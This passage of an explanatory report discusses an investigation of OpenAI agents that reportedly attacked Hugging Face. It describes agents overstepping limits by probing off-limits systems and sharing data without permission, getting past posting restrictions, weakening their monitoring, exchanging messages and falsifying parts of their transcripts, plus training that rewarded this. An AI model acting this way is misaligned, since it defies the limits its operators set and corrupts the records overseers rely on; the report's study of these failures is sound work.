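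The records are fairly complete. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Those covered only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack, and would have made the agents look more single-minded than they were. OpenAI later supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and, for 93 of them, found the exact step at which an agent had written the message.

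Gaps this small could hide a rare event, such as a few agents plotting separately, but probably not a different overall pattern. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

A more serious weakness is that people could not read so much material in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies also made up about 5% of the attackers. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR worried that the model might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which is the error that Jervis thought people make about foreign governments. Even the figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement, although the messages can be counted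 directly.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR was not asked to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

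METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about what happened before July.

### Trained persistence

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, while the instructions for a public contest said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent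 an hour getting past the restrictions and posted the results on GitHub.

The conflicting instructions make it hard to say how far the model was defying anyone. OpenAI had similar trouble in October with the agents that weakened their monitoring. A trained habit of not giving up could explain how a goal as minor as passing a test led to an attack on another company. The habit doesn't replace the goal as an explanation, because an agent has to persist at something.

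OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchange of messages. This may have been because they had more time to find the messages, not because they were more determined. If an agent had a 1% chance of finding them each hour (an invented figure), it would have about a 10% chance of finding them within 10 hours and a 39% chance within 50.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible exercises, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. Its own review of training makes this sound less rare. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and shared data without permission, and training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended these rewards, but they probably made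 the agents readier to use the opportunity when it came.

Researchers could test the explanation by running the exercises again and telling some of the agents, truthfully, that nobody will check how they get their answers. If the false belief about scoring drove the attack, those agents should submit their answers and stop. OpenAI has deactivated the main model and withdrawn it from research, so for now the experiment would have to use a different model.
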